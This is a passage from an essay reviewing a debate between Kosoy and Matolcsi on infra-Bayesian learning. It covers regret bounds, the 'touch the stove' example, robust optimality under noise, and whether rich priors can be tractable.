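He is right on this point. An agent can learn any class of infra-bandits while exploring in a vanishing share of rounds. In the example above, the regret bound allows the agent to touch the stove in every round, which is more often than exploration requires.

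Kosoy accepts that the regret bound doesn't rule this behaviour out but doubts that a natural algorithm would show it. An algorithm like UCB occasionally picks a hypothesis that is plausible given the record and follows the policy that is optimal under it, so it should touch the stove only if doing so is beneficial under some plausible hypothesis. The simple rule for infra-bandits, which mostly takes the action with the best average so far, supports her view. If the good luck is equally common whether or not the agent touches the stove, the average loss is 5 with touching and 4 without, so the agent soon stops touching it except in rare trials.

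This reply shows that a designer can avoid the problem in simple cases, but not that low regret is a sufficient requirement. Kosoy adds the condition that the algorithm must follow a reasonable optimal policy. A partial hypothesis can have many optimal policies. Under the hypothesis that the stove burns and anything else may happen, "never touch the stove" is optimal, but so is "touch it only after something good has happened", provided the good event outweighs the burn.

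### Robustly optimal policies

Kosoy tried to exclude the unreasonable policies with a stronger requirement, robust optimality. A policy is robustly optimal for a hypothesis if it is the limit, as noise goes to zero, of policies that are optimal for the hypothesis with a little noise added. This resembles trembling-hand equilibrium in game theory, where each player allows for small mistakes by the others.

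Her example has two observations, $p$ and $q$, with losses 0 and 1, and two actions, $a$ and $b$, with losses 0 and 0.1. Under the hypothesis that anything may happen, the adversary always picks $q$. Always taking $a$ is optimal. Taking $b$ after each $p$ and $a$ otherwise is also optimal, because the adversary could only make the agent lose 0.1 by picking $p$, which would spare it a loss of 1. With a little noise, $p$ sometimes occurs even when the adversary picks $q$, and taking $b$ after it then adds 0.1 to the loss for no benefit, so only the policy of always taking $a$ is robustly optimal.

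Kosoy proposed requiring the agent's policy to converge to a robustly optimal policy for the true hypothesis, but withdrew the proposal in a later comment because several partial hypotheses can be true at once. If taking $b$ prevents $q$, the hypothesis that anything may happen is true, and so is a narrower hypothesis that includes this effect. The best policy under the narrower hypothesis is to take $b$, so no single policy is robustly optimal for both.

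She then considered requiring only that the policy be robustly optimal for some narrower version of the true hypothesis. This requirement is too weak to exclude the strange policy. "Anything may happen" has narrower versions under which taking $b$ after $p$ causes another $p$, and the strange policy is robustly optimal for some of them, even if the actual environment doesn't work that way.

The requirement works better if the agent starts from the hypothesis that the environment doesn't respond to its actions. Every narrower version of that hypothesis recommends always taking $a$. But to express the hypothesis with finitely many hidden states, the theory would need an adversary that can't see everything that happens. Kosoy was unsure whether the resulting requirement would be consistent. She guessed it would be if the agent could randomize without the adversary noticing, but the theory would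 then probably lose its treatment of Newcomb's problem.

She tentatively concludes that an agent never finishes learning that the stove only burns. If the agent's prior is rich enough, touching the stove might always help in some way, either by causing something good or through a predictor that responds to the agent's policy. Only an agent with a perfect model of its environment, which would never be pleasantly surprised, could stop checking.

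This is a sound argument for touching the stove now and then, because no finite record refutes every claim of a hidden benefit, such as the bonus that an agent unlocks only by a long enough run of bad actions. But it justifies only rare tests of particular claims, and Matolcsi's agent may burn its hand constantly without testing anything. His examples show that low regret against the guaranteed value is too weak as a definition of good learning, though not that any algorithm people would actually use behaves this way, and he calls the first example contrived.

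### How detailed the hypotheses have to be

Both sides agree that a richer hypothesis class leaves less luck unexplained and therefore less room for bad behaviour. They disagree about whether an agent can have a rich enough class. Matolcsi concludes that partial hypotheses improve on complete ones but would still have to describe the world in great detail. He doubts that anyone can usefully say which hypotheses are detailed enough and still fit into an agent much smaller than its environment.

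Kosoy thinks it is natural to assume that a prior can be both rich and tractable. She argues that a version of the universal prior with limited computing time almost qualifies, and fails only because certain computational problems are hard. Deep learning shows that simple algorithms can do well in many different domains, and she expects this to have a mathematical explanation, probably one that involves such a prior. An agent could also represent some hypotheses symbolically, as people do, instead of simulating them.

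These are reasons to look for such a prior, but the argument about the square-free sequence depends on regret bounds, which deep learning lacks despite its success. Kosoy and Pathak's hardness results for robust bandits also show how easily a class of partial hypotheses can become intractable.
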